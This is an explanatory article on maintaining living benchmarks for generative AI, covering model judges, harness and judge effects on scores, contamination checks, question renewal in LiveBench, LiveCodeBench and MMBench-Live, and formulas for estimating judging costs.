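# Living benchmarks for generative AI: keeping an evaluation current and paying for model judges

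## What a living benchmark is and how a model judges answers

A benchmark for generative AI is a set of questions or tasks with a procedure for giving them to AI models and scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress over time. The maintainers of a living benchmark keep changing it after publication by adding new models, replacing questions and revising the scoring. In many of these evaluations, a second AI model grades the answers. Every addition then costs money, and every score depends partly on the model that did the grading.

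An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a contestant is a model whose answers are being evaluated. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a single attempt at an item a trial. The guide comes from NAAIMES, an international network of ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, that works on AI measurement. Evaluators often run several trials per item because the same model can answer the same question differently.

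### A question without an answer key

A short program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key, but some questions can't have a key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of models as graders, gives this example: "What are some business etiquette norms when doing business in Japan?"

Zheng and colleagues show two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. Both cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and table manners. GPT-3.5 adds advice on wearing dark suits and learning a few Japanese phrases, while Vicuna adds that meetings follow a hierarchy and that communication tends to be indirect. Nobody could list every acceptable answer to such a question in advance, and Zheng and colleagues also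 dismiss older automatic measures of how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. Human grading is slow and expensive, so the study used GPT-4 instead. It agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

A model in that role is called a judge. The question also needs a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits under which a contestant runs. The harness for the etiquette question is little more than a prompt and a maximum answer length. A contestant that has to repair software needs far more, such as a file system, a way to run code and a rule for when to stop.

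### Pointwise, rubric and pairwise judging

In pointwise judging, the judge sees the question and one answer, and returns a score. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to first write a short explanation considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then rate the answer from 1 to 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, gives a sample prompt that uses the same scale but lists only helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, so an 8 doesn't mean the same thing under both prompts. Pointwise scores are also coarse, so two decent answers on Japanese etiquette may well both get an 8. Zheng and colleagues expect such absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results do when the judge changes.

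In rubric judging, the judge compares each answer with a list of criteria instead of relying on a general impression. A maintainer might write four checks for the etiquette question. The two printed answers would meet them as follows.

| Does the answer tell the reader... | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| to handle business cards with both hands? | Yes | No |
| to be punctual? | Yes | Yes |
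| how to dress? | Yes | No |
| that communication tends to be indirect? | No | Yes |

If the score is the share of checks met, GPT-3.5 wins by three to two. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) uses a stricter default rule, under which an output passes only if the judge answers Yes to every check, so both answers fail. The choice of criteria matters just as much, since the two models tie if the question about dress is dropped. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) distinguishes calling the judge separately for each criterion from calling it once for all of them. It describes separate calls as common for open-ended tasks, with the judge writing a critique before each true-or-false verdict. Running four checks on one answer this way takes four calls.

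In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. On the etiquette question, GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer when that answer came first, and Vicuna's when the order was reversed. Zheng and colleagues call the judge twice, once in each order, and award a win only if the same answer wins both times, so this pair counts as a tie. The section "Replacing the judge" covers such errors.

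Comparing every pair among *n* models takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons per item, which is 10 for five models and 435 for thirty. Maintainers can avoid most of these by comparing each model's answers only with those of a fixed reference model, so that thirty models need thirty comparisons per item. However, a pairwise verdict does not measure absolute quality, and the better of two answers may still be bad.

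### The table behind a score

A benchmark is like a table with one row for each contestant, one column for each item and a score in every cell. The number on a public leaderboard is usually some average of the scores in a row. Each score also depends on a judge and a harness, so a complete label for a cell would name the contestant, item, judge and harness.

How much the judge matters is visible in an experiment by Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*. They took the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues had published, and let five models both answer them and grade all the answers, including their own. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the average scores out of 10:

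| Contestant | Judge: Qwen | Judge: Llama | Judge: GPT | Judge: Gemini | Judge: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Qwen's score is 5.99 or 8.39, depending on the judge. Claude ranks first when Llama is the judge, and GPT ranks first when GPT is. Gemini ranks first with every other judge, tied with Qwen when Qwen is the judge.

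Zhu and colleagues separate the influences on a score with a simple sum. For one contestant, the score that judge *ℓ* gives to the contestant's *j*-th answer to question *i* is

$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

Here μ is the average score the whole panel of judges would give the contestant, α is the effect of the particular question, β is the chance variation in the particular run, γ is the leniency or severity of the judge relative to the panel, and ε is the remaining variation. Averaging over more questions shrinks the α, β and ε terms, but not γ if a single judge grades everything. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the variance between questions was 0.393 and the variance between judges was 0.427. Averaging over 80 questions reduces the question effect's contribution to the variance of the final score to about 0.005, while the judge effect still contributes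 0.427 if there is only one judge.

The harness can change scores by as much. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the test and records the results, from the agent harness or scaffold, which gives a model its tools and lets it act in many steps. "Harness" alone can mean either. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a similar effect on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, which tests fixing reported bugs in real programs. The scores of one model in different harnesses spanned a median of 15.6 percentage points. Repeat entries of the same model in the same harness spanned a median of 5.4 points, so chance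 and small revisions explain only part of the gap.

The size of the effect varies with the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models. The agreement coefficient ranged from 0.15 on a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research. The lower estimate is very uncertain (its interval is 0.004 to 0.577), but a maintainer still cannot assume that a ranking from one harness will hold in another.

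NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always grade outputs in the same way, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. Whether they should also hold the prompts and settings constant depends on their purpose, since a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what that model can do.

### Contestants, items and judges change at different times

The models, questions and judge in a living benchmark change at different times. Models are added as companies release them, and Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) announced that the research group would in many cases add results on the day of release. *LiveBench* adds and updates questions every month, mainly because published questions end up in the training data of later models. It doesn't use a model judge, because it scores answers against objectively correct values. In benchmarks that do use one, the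 maintainers replace the judge when its provider withdraws it or when they prefer a better or cheaper one.

Suppose a maintainer tests model P in January on 100 items, replaces 30 of the items in March, changes the judge in May and tests model Q in June. The leaderboard lists both scores side by side, but the two models shared only 70 items and were graded by different judges. If Q leads by four points, the lead may come from the model, from the new items or from a more lenient judge, and we can't tell which from the two averages alone.

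Version numbers at least make such changes visible. NAAIMES recommends version labels whose first digit changes when the design changes significantly and whose last digit changes when a bug is fixed. *RealVuln* (2026), a self-described living benchmark for tools that search code for security flaws, computes an identifier from the correct answers, the prompts and the exact copies of the code being tested. The identifier changes if any of these change, and older scores remain valid for the version that produced them.

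### HELM, a living benchmark that stopped growing

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), was an early and influential attempt at a living benchmark. It tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, each a task in a particular domain and language. Much of its value came from filling gaps in earlier testing. Before HELM, researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the benchmark's 16 core scenarios; the Stanford team raised that to 96%, under standardized conditions. Their stated aim was a "living benchmark for the community, continuously updated" with new scenarios, models and metrics.

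The need for updates was clear at launch. In the launch announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) noted that Meta had released a new model, Galactica, the day before, and that they had not yet tested models that two other companies had made available within the past week.

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) records that HELM covered 37 models in version 0.2.2 and added seven in version 0.2.3. HELM ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios. A model's score can therefore change when other models are added. For example, a model that beats 27 of its 36 rivals on every scenario has a win rate of 75%. If all seven new models beat it on every scenario, its win rate falls to 27 out of 43, or 63%, even though its answers are the same.

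The team later used the same software to build more leaderboards, including ones for images, audio and medicine. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) appeared as late as December 2025. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since June 1, 2026, volunteers maintain the project as best they can but will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. The code and existing results stay public, and the volunteers still accept widely used models and scenarios into the software. Corrections have not stopped entirely, as an erratum to the Arabic leaderboard is dated June 3, 2026. But the published tables are now a historical record, and repeating an old run may become impossible as companies withdraw the models.

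### Two formulas for strength and difficulty

Raw averages and win rates depend on which items and rivals are in the table. Two statistical models are meant to correct for this when estimating a contestant's strength.

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, applies to pairwise results. It gives each contestant a strength *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

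$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Leaderboards often show these strengths as ratings on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. With ratings *R*, the same formula reads

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B. Those odds, 64 to 36, correspond to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or almost exactly 100 points. If B is also 100 points ahead of a third model, C, then A leads C by 200 points, and the formula predicts that A will win 76% of their comparisons, even if no judge has ever compared the two. A leaderboard can therefore rank many models from a fraction of the possible pairs.

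Ratings rely on the assumption that a single number can describe each model. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce those results. Ratings also have no natural zero, since adding 500 points to every model's rating changes no prediction. Maintainers who want to compare ratings over time therefore need an anchor, a model or item whose value they hold fixed.

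Item response theory comes from educational testing and applies to answers that are right or wrong. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) sets out its basic form, the Rasch model, in which contestant *m* has an ability θ and item *n* a difficulty *b*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_n)}}$$

The curve is the same as in Bradley-Terry, with an item in place of the opponent. A contestant of ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly on an item of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. If maintainers replace a set of items of difficulty 0 with items of difficulty 2, the contestant's average score will drop from about 73% to about 27% while its ability stays at 1. With good estimates of the difficulties, an analyst can recover the same ability from either score.

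The many-facet Rasch model is an extension that adds terms for other influences on a score, such as the judge's severity. If a strict judge has a severity of 0.5, the analyst subtracts that too, and the contestant's chance of passing the item of difficulty 0 falls from 73% to 62%. Statisticians at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have applied a broader family of such statistical models to 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks to estimate how difficult the items are and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

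## When to replace questions and when to retest models

Maintainers need evidence of a problem before they change a living benchmark, because every change costs money (the next section estimates how much) and makes old and new scores harder to compare. Saturation, contamination, faulty questions and outdated tasks each have different signs.

### Signs that a set of questions needs attention

A benchmark is saturated when its best contestants score so high that it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives HumanEval, a 2021 set of short programming exercises, as an example. The Rasch formula shows why items that are too easy separate contestants poorly. On items of difficulty 0, contestants with abilities of 3 and 4 get about 95% and 98% right, a gap of three points. On items of difficulty 3.5, they get about 38% and 62% right, a gap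 of 24 points.

Whether a three-point gap between models is enough depends on the number of questions. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test with 899 questions, gaps of less than about two points are too small to distinguish from chance. A benchmark is saturated when the gaps among its top models fall below such a limit, which can happen well short of 100%. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores about 96%. Very hard questions also fail to separate models. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) left out the hardest programming-contest problems because most models scored close to zero on them.

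Contamination also produces high scores, but only for the models that saw the questions in training. The clearest sign is a fall in one model's score on questions published after its training data ends. A gap between an old public test and a newer one is weaker evidence. A small DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on an extended version of HumanEval and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Many other models scored about the same on both tests, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because the newer problems were harder. Jain and colleagues suspect that some developers had fitted their models too closely to HumanEval-style exercises, which can happen even if the exact questions never leak.

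An item is faulty if its key is wrong, its wording is ambiguous or the grading program misreads the answers. In June 2024 the maintainers of *LiveBench* removed a reasoning task called house_traversal because ambiguous parsing had produced misleading results. Maintainers can look for such faults where strong models fail and weaker ones succeed. For example, in *GardenBench*, a daily test of everyday tasks (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 5% on questions about paint colors, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 44%. The grading program accepts only an exact match, and Anthropic's models often added explanations that the prompt had forbidden. Someone would have to read the answers to tell whether Opus 5 got the colors or the format wrong.

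Some items have a correct answer key but allow a shortcut, so a model can pass without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. High scores are a good reason to look for shortcuts. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for them in CORE-Bench, which tests the ability to reproduce published research, and released a corrected version.

Outdated tasks are harder to detect from scores alone. According to Lambert's *Lecture 12*, from a course on training language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and their headline benchmark scores were too close to settle which model to use. People who used the models found differences in usability, fit with a product and behavior over long tasks. If users consistently prefer one of two models that a benchmark ranks as equal, new questions of the same type won't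 help.

### LiveBench replaces questions in portions

*LiveBench* had 1,000 questions in 18 tasks after its first update. Its maintainers plan to replace about a sixth of them each month, renewing the whole set roughly every six months. They draw many questions from recent material. For one task, a program inserts misspellings into the abstract of a new scientific paper, and the model must restore the text. The original abstract is the answer key, so grading needs no judge, and the maintainers can produce a new batch quickly. They withhold the newest questions for a month, which keeps about a sixth of the current test unpublished.

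To control difficulty, the maintainers loosely aim for a success rate of 30% to 70% among the top models on each task, and they replace the oldest and easiest tasks first. Age and difficulty can conflict as criteria, since an old task that is still hard may stay longer than six months. Removing easy tasks first also makes the benchmark harder by design, so a lower average in a later version doesn't mean models have become worse.

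After two updates, the maintainers reported a rank correlation above 0.997 between each version and the next, where 1 means an identical order. The mean and median scores had fallen by about 1.2%. These results are weak evidence that a fully renewed test would be stable. The first update only added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000, so each version shared most of its questions with the next.

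The types of task also change. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, counts seven categories on the LiveBench leaderboard, up from six. LiveBench's overall score was originally a plain average of the categories. Under that rule, adding a seventh category reduces the weight of each older one from 17% to 14%, even if none of their questions change.

### LiveCodeBench gives every question a date

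LiveCodeBench adds new questions and keeps the old ones. Jain and colleagues collected 511 problems from three programming-contest websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. They recorded the date of each contest so they can score a new model only on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. Their main comparison covers the 349 problems published from September 2023 onward, because DeepSeek's models had probably seen earlier ones. GPT-4o may still have seen some of these 349, since its training data runs until November 2023.

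A program grades each solution by running it on an average of 17 test cases, so no model judge is needed. Maintainers can also use stored results to recompute an old model's score for any period without running the model again.

The contest websites rate their problems by difficulty, so if the mix of easy, medium and hard problems differs between periods, users can compare models within one of these groups. The first collection had 182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard problems.

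Comparing scores by problem release date revealed likely contamination. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, when DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onward, which matched its official training cutoff. Harder problems probably don't explain these drops, because GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models showed no comparable fall over the same months. Scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly steady, which suggests that the contamination mainly involved LeetCode.

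This design depends on a continuing supply of new problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release as of July 10, 2026 contained 1,055 problems and covered contests through April 2025. A model with a later training cutoff could have seen any of them. Even when a problem is newer than the cutoff, its contest authors may have reworked an old idea that the model has already learned.

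### MMBench-Live has models write the new questions

MMBench is a multiple-choice test for models that process both images and text. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automated the test's renewal in three stages.

1. Models describe each task in the original test, along with visual features that often recur in it. Questions about spatial relations, for example, often use maps.
2. A search program looks for new images, and a judge checks the first ten results. If fewer than seven suit the task, a language model rewrites the search query, for at most three rounds.
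3. Models write a question, an answer and a plan for working out the answer. Tools that detect objects, estimate depth or read text then carry out the plan. A language model that can't see the image answers from the tools' output, and the pipeline keeps the question only if both answers match.

One update produced 5,900 questions in one to two hours for about $30. Human checkers found that 96.06% of the questions they sampled had correct answers. The pipeline preserves the mix of tasks, the number of answer options and some of the visual style, but it doesn't measure each question's difficulty or keep it constant.

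Liu and colleagues compared six small open models on the old and new tests. The rank correlation was 0.83 for overall scores but only 0.43 across individual tasks. They also built a second version in which Qwen models replaced GPT-5 Mini in the first two stages. The overall scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Contestant | GPT-based version | Qwen-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 83.10 | 79.97 |
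| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 83.04 | 80.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 80.41 | 82.45 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 77.18 | 74.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 74.83 | 72.05 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 73.85 | 70.73 |

The two versions rank the bottom three models in the same order but reverse first and third place. Both have a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original MMBench, so the reversal can't be detected from that figure. In the GPT-based version, the gap between first and second place is about four questions, while an error rate of 4% implies that more than 200 questions have wrong answers. Qwen3-VL came first on the version that its own model family helped to build, which might indicate favoritism. But Qwen2.5-VL fell to third on the same version, and a single swap of builders isn't enough to establish whether there was favoritism.

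The new questions appear less familiar to models. Liu and colleagues measured how much more confident Qwen2.5-VL was on questions in their original wording than on paraphrases, since memorized wording should raise confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.0118 for MMBench and 0.0060 for the new version. Both differences are statistically significant, so renewal weakened the sign of memorization but didn't remove it. The method can't detect whether a model has seen an image before.

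### Keeping questions private

Maintainers can also keep a test unpublished and never replace its questions. The difficulty then stays constant, so scores from different years remain comparable. However, outsiders can't check the questions for flaws, and the test isn't completely secret, because a company that hosts a model receives every question an evaluator sends to it.

Maintainers can measure contamination directly by splitting one pool of questions at random, so that both halves are about equally difficult, and publishing only one half. Suppose model A scores 80% on the public half and 70% on the private half, while model B scores 72% and 71%. A's score drops nine points more than B's, which suggests that A was exposed to the public questions, provided that the halves are large enough to rule out chance. Maintainers need a new private half once they publish the old one or have reason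 to think that developers have trained on it.

### GardenBench repeats the same questions every day

A score can go out of date even if the questions don't change, because companies sometimes alter a hosted model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

GardenBench is meant to catch such changes cheaply. It has just over 100 pass-or-fail tests in 11 groups, such as naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a word or counting the clothes in a closet. A full run costs about $50 and takes up to an hour. The tests are short, and a program compares each response with an answer key. The researchers don't publish the questions. They scheduled daily runs at 2 a.m. from August 17 to August 31, 2026, but tested the most expensive models less often.

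Every model's accuracy varied from day to day, with no steady rise or fall. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 72%. Sol was ahead on August 17, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on August 23 and 26. In an earlier trial, Sol reached almost 75% on July 26 and dropped back the next day. OpenAI announced a change to the model on July 29, and the researchers suggest a connection, but the timing alone doesn't establish one.

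Chance could explain much of this variation. Suppose a model always gets the same result on 80 of 100 questions and has a 50% chance on each of the other 20. Its score then has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25), or 2.2 points, even if nobody changes the model. Two such models whose true averages are one point apart would rank in the wrong order on roughly a third of days. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues don't report repeated runs on the same day, so readers can't separate chance from real changes in their results.

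To separate them, a maintainer can run the test several times on one day and use the spread in scores as a baseline. The maintainer can also include an open model run from a saved copy. That model can't change, so an unusual shift in its score suggests a fault in the harness. With those controls, maintainers could use a small daily test to decide when to repeat a larger, more expensive evaluation.

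### The case for fixed tests

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He has studied both how they fail and why they have driven progress anyway. One reason is that models tend to keep the same ranking even when changes distort their scores.

The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that was the main test of image recognition in the 2010s. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built a new test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed. Salaudeen and Hardt later created ImageNot, a dataset of similar size with very different contents. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot, and the designs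 ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

If rankings are this robust, researchers who only want to know which of two methods is better can keep an old test. This saves the cost of renewing it and keeps new results comparable with old ones.

The ImageNot result, however, comes from models that all learned from the same data. Developers of language models each choose their own training data, which may include the test. If exposure to the test raises every score by five points, the ranking stays the same, but if it raises only one model's score, the ranking may change. DeepSeek's results on the older LeetCode problems are an example of uneven exposure. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed giving every model the same additional training on the relevant type of task before the test, so that all are equally prepared. Evaluators must be able to train the models to do this, which companies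 don't always allow for hosted models.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved a limit to changing tests in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They studied a process in which people look for cases that the current model gets wrong, developers use those cases to train the next model, and a majority vote then combines the models. Performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds.

An example with 1,000 cases, adapted from one of their proofs, shows both the gain and the remaining errors:

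| Model | Cases it gets wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1–100 | 10% |
| Second | 1–10 and 101–190 | 10% |
| Third | 1–10 and 191–280 | 10% |
| Majority vote | 1–10 | 1% |

The vote corrects every error that only one model makes, but not the ten that all three share. The theorem implies that, in unfavorable cases, more rounds of the same process won't remove errors like these. The limits are stricter when the people who label the cases disagree. Combining models in several layers is more complex but guarantees more progress.

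These results are about using difficult cases for training, so they aren't an argument against testing finished models on new questions. But maintainers who choose questions by looking for failures face a related problem. Suppose models P and Q each solve half of a large pool of questions, and whether one solves a question is unrelated to whether the other does. If the maintainers keep only the questions that P fails, P will score 0% and Q about 50%, although the two are equally good. LiveBench's target of a 30% to 70% success rate among several top models reduces this bias, because the selection doesn't depend on a single model's failures.

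### Why a stable ranking is not enough

A high rank correlation can hide large changes among the best models, which are often the ones readers care about. If the top four of 40 models completely reversed their order, Spearman's rank correlation, the usual measure, would still be 0.998, because the many pairs of models that are far apart in ability keep it high. LiveBench's 0.997 would not rule out such a reversal among 40 models.

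The results for *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* have a similar limitation. Its developers repeatedly drew random halves of the 899 questions and ranked the top ten models again. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed first in 94% of the draws, and the average Kendall correlation with the full ranking was 0.89, so on average two or three of the 45 pairs of models switched order. Some agreement was inevitable because each half came from the full test, and the experiment can't show how new questions would change the ranking. The developers also caution against reading much into the order of models in the middle of the table, where scores are close.

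Rankings also don't show absolute performance. A company that needs 95% of its customers' questions answered correctly can't learn from a ranking whether any model is good enough. The ranking stays the same whether all models improve by ten points or all gain ten points from leaked questions. A stable ranking is therefore enough to choose between clearly separated models or methods, but not to choose between close competitors, measure progress or decide whether a model meets a standard.

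### Choosing between repair, replacement and retirement

Maintainers should rule out chance and faulty items first, because these can look like the other problems. Wrong answers in the key can keep all the leading models at 96%, which looks like saturation. A grading program that rejects a new answer format can make a model seem to have gotten worse. Repeating a run and reading the failed answers is usually cheaper than writing new questions.

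A repair needs a public record because it can change scores as much as new questions do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists the old and new version codes of games that the organization revised in April 2026. On the same date, ARC Prize changed its human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player. The median is normally an easier standard, so the same performance could earn a higher score. Maintainers who have stored the contestants' answers or actions can apply a scoring change like this to old results by regrading them.

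Replacing questions is appropriate when they are exposed or too easy but the type of task is still useful. Replacing only some at a time leaves consecutive versions with questions in common, which can be used to link their scores (see "Linking scores from different versions").

Retiring a test is appropriate when its task is no longer worth measuring. In November 2026 the leaderboard company Arena retired its Tool Hallucination index and renamed another index when it reorganized its ranking of AI agents, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). Removing a test from a combined index also changes the index, as revisions by the testing firm Artificial Analysis show (see "Checking whether two published scores can be compared").

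Nadgir and colleagues argue that maintainers often retire a benchmark too early. After accuracy on CORE-Bench saturated, they used it to study efficiency, reliability, the relative importance of the model and its harness, and the benefit of having humans work with agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* describes 19 tasks they added to find out whether success carried over to fields such as physics and engineering. Two agents that solve 98% of the tasks may still differ greatly in cost, or in how many tasks they solve on every attempt. A saturated test can also check whether a new version of a model has lost an old ability.

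Working down the following table puts the cheapest checks first.

| Sign | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A score or rank moves slightly on unchanged questions | Repeat the run on the same day | No change if the move is within the usual spread |
| A hosted model's score shifts by more than that spread | Test a saved model under the same harness | Retest the hosted model and date both scores; keep the questions |
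| Strong models fail items that weaker ones pass | Read the answers, the key and the grading code | Repair the item and regrade stored answers |
| Contestants pass without doing the intended work | Read the record of their steps | Close the shortcut and rerun the affected models |
| One model does much worse on newer or private items | See whether other models fall on the same items | Replace the exposed items, or score only on later ones |
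| The leaders' gaps are too small to resolve | Remove faulty items and recalculate | Add harder items if accuracy still matters; otherwise compare cost and reliability |
| Users' choices no longer follow the scores | Compare the tasks with current use | Retire the task, keep its old results public and design a new one |

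## Estimating what a judged evaluation costs

Adding a model, replacing a question or repeating a run means paying for both the evaluated models' answers and the judge's verdicts. Maintainers should estimate these costs separately, because the cost of the answers depends on the evaluated models' prices and the length of their answers, while the cost of judging depends on the judge's price and the number of comparisons the design requires.

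### Paying for answers and paying for verdicts

HELM is an early example of a benchmark on which answers were expensive to generate. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the fees for testing one hosted model in 2022 ranged from $85 to $10,926. Each open model took between 540 and 4,200 hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The total for 30 models was roughly $100,000, which covered running the models but not judging their answers.

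PaperBench has both costs. In this OpenAI benchmark, AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a judge checks the results against rubrics with 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. When OpenAI's o1 model is the contestant, its attempts cost about $400 per paper. The cost of grading them depends on the judge:

| | o3-mini as judge | o1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at 20 papers | $8,000 | $8,000 |
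| Grading per paper | $66 | about $830 |
| Grading for 20 papers | $1,320 | about $16,600 |
| Grading as a share of the total | 14% | 67% |

The attempts are the same in both columns. Grading costs about 16 cents per criterion with o3-mini and $2 with o1, so changing the judge alone can turn grading from a minor expense into the largest one. OpenAI also offers a variant that doesn't run the submitted code. This halves the cost of the attempts and reduces grading to $10 per paper, but it doesn't test whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

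Few researchers report what their judges cost, as Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Leaderboards*. They test models inside complete applications, such as one that moves an Oracle database to PostgreSQL. In one file-conversion test, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files, so a budget for the conversions alone would have covered less than a third of the total.

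### The judging formula

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and they charge different prices for input and output. The cost of judging one contestant is

$$C = n \times c \times r \times (t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

Here *n* is the number of items, *c* is the number of judge calls per item, and *r* is the average number of attempts needed to get a usable verdict. The *t* terms are the input and output tokens per call, and the *p* terms are the prices per token.

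Suppose a maintainer has 500 items and compares each contestant's answers with those of a reference model. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, so each item takes two calls. Each call has 500 output tokens and 3,000 input tokens: 500 for the question, 1,000 for each answer and 500 for the instructions. The judge's provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

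The input then costs 0.6 cents per call and the output 0.5 cents, for a total of 1.1 cents. Each contestant needs 1,000 calls, which cost $11, so judging 40 contestants costs $440.

The formula needs separate prices for input and output because output costs much more per token. In the example, output is 14% of the tokens but 45% of the cost. The difference can be greater when a model works in many steps and rereads its earlier work each time. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the spending of coding agents at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, output was 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost. Cached input, which the provider had recently processed and charged for at a lower rate, was about 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost. If a judge's provider offers such a discount, the formula needs a third price.

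The number of calls depends on the judging method. A pointwise judge reads only one answer, so each call in the example would have 2,000 input tokens and cost 0.9 cents. With one call per item, that is $4.50 per contestant. Judging four rubric criteria in separate calls of the same length would cost $18 per contestant.

Retries usually add little to the cost. They are needed when a call times out or returns a verdict that the grading program can't read. If 5% of attempts fail and cost as much as successful ones, *r* is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and the $11 becomes $11.58. A much higher failure rate suggests a fault in the prompt or the program that is worth fixing.

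Deliberate repeats cost far more. Grynets and colleagues found that a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to make its output most repeatable. Collecting three verdicts in each order would reduce this noise but raise the cost from $11 to $33. Repeating the contestant's work multiplies the cost of both running and judging it. Hugging Face estimates that a full PaperBench evaluation with the cheaper judge costs about $9,500, so eight runs would cost about $76,000.

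Maintainers rarely know the token counts in advance, but they can estimate them with a pilot. In the example, judging 25 items for a few contestants, including the one that writes the longest answers, costs about 55 cents per contestant. The pilot should use the intended judge, because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens and some write much longer explanations than others.

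The same arithmetic gives the cost of the answers. If a contestant costs the same per token as the judge, reads a 500-token question and writes a 1,000-token answer, each answer costs 1.1 cents and all 500 cost $5.50. A reasoning model may write another 9,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. This raises the cost of the answers to $50.50, but the judging still costs $11 if the judge reads only the final answers.

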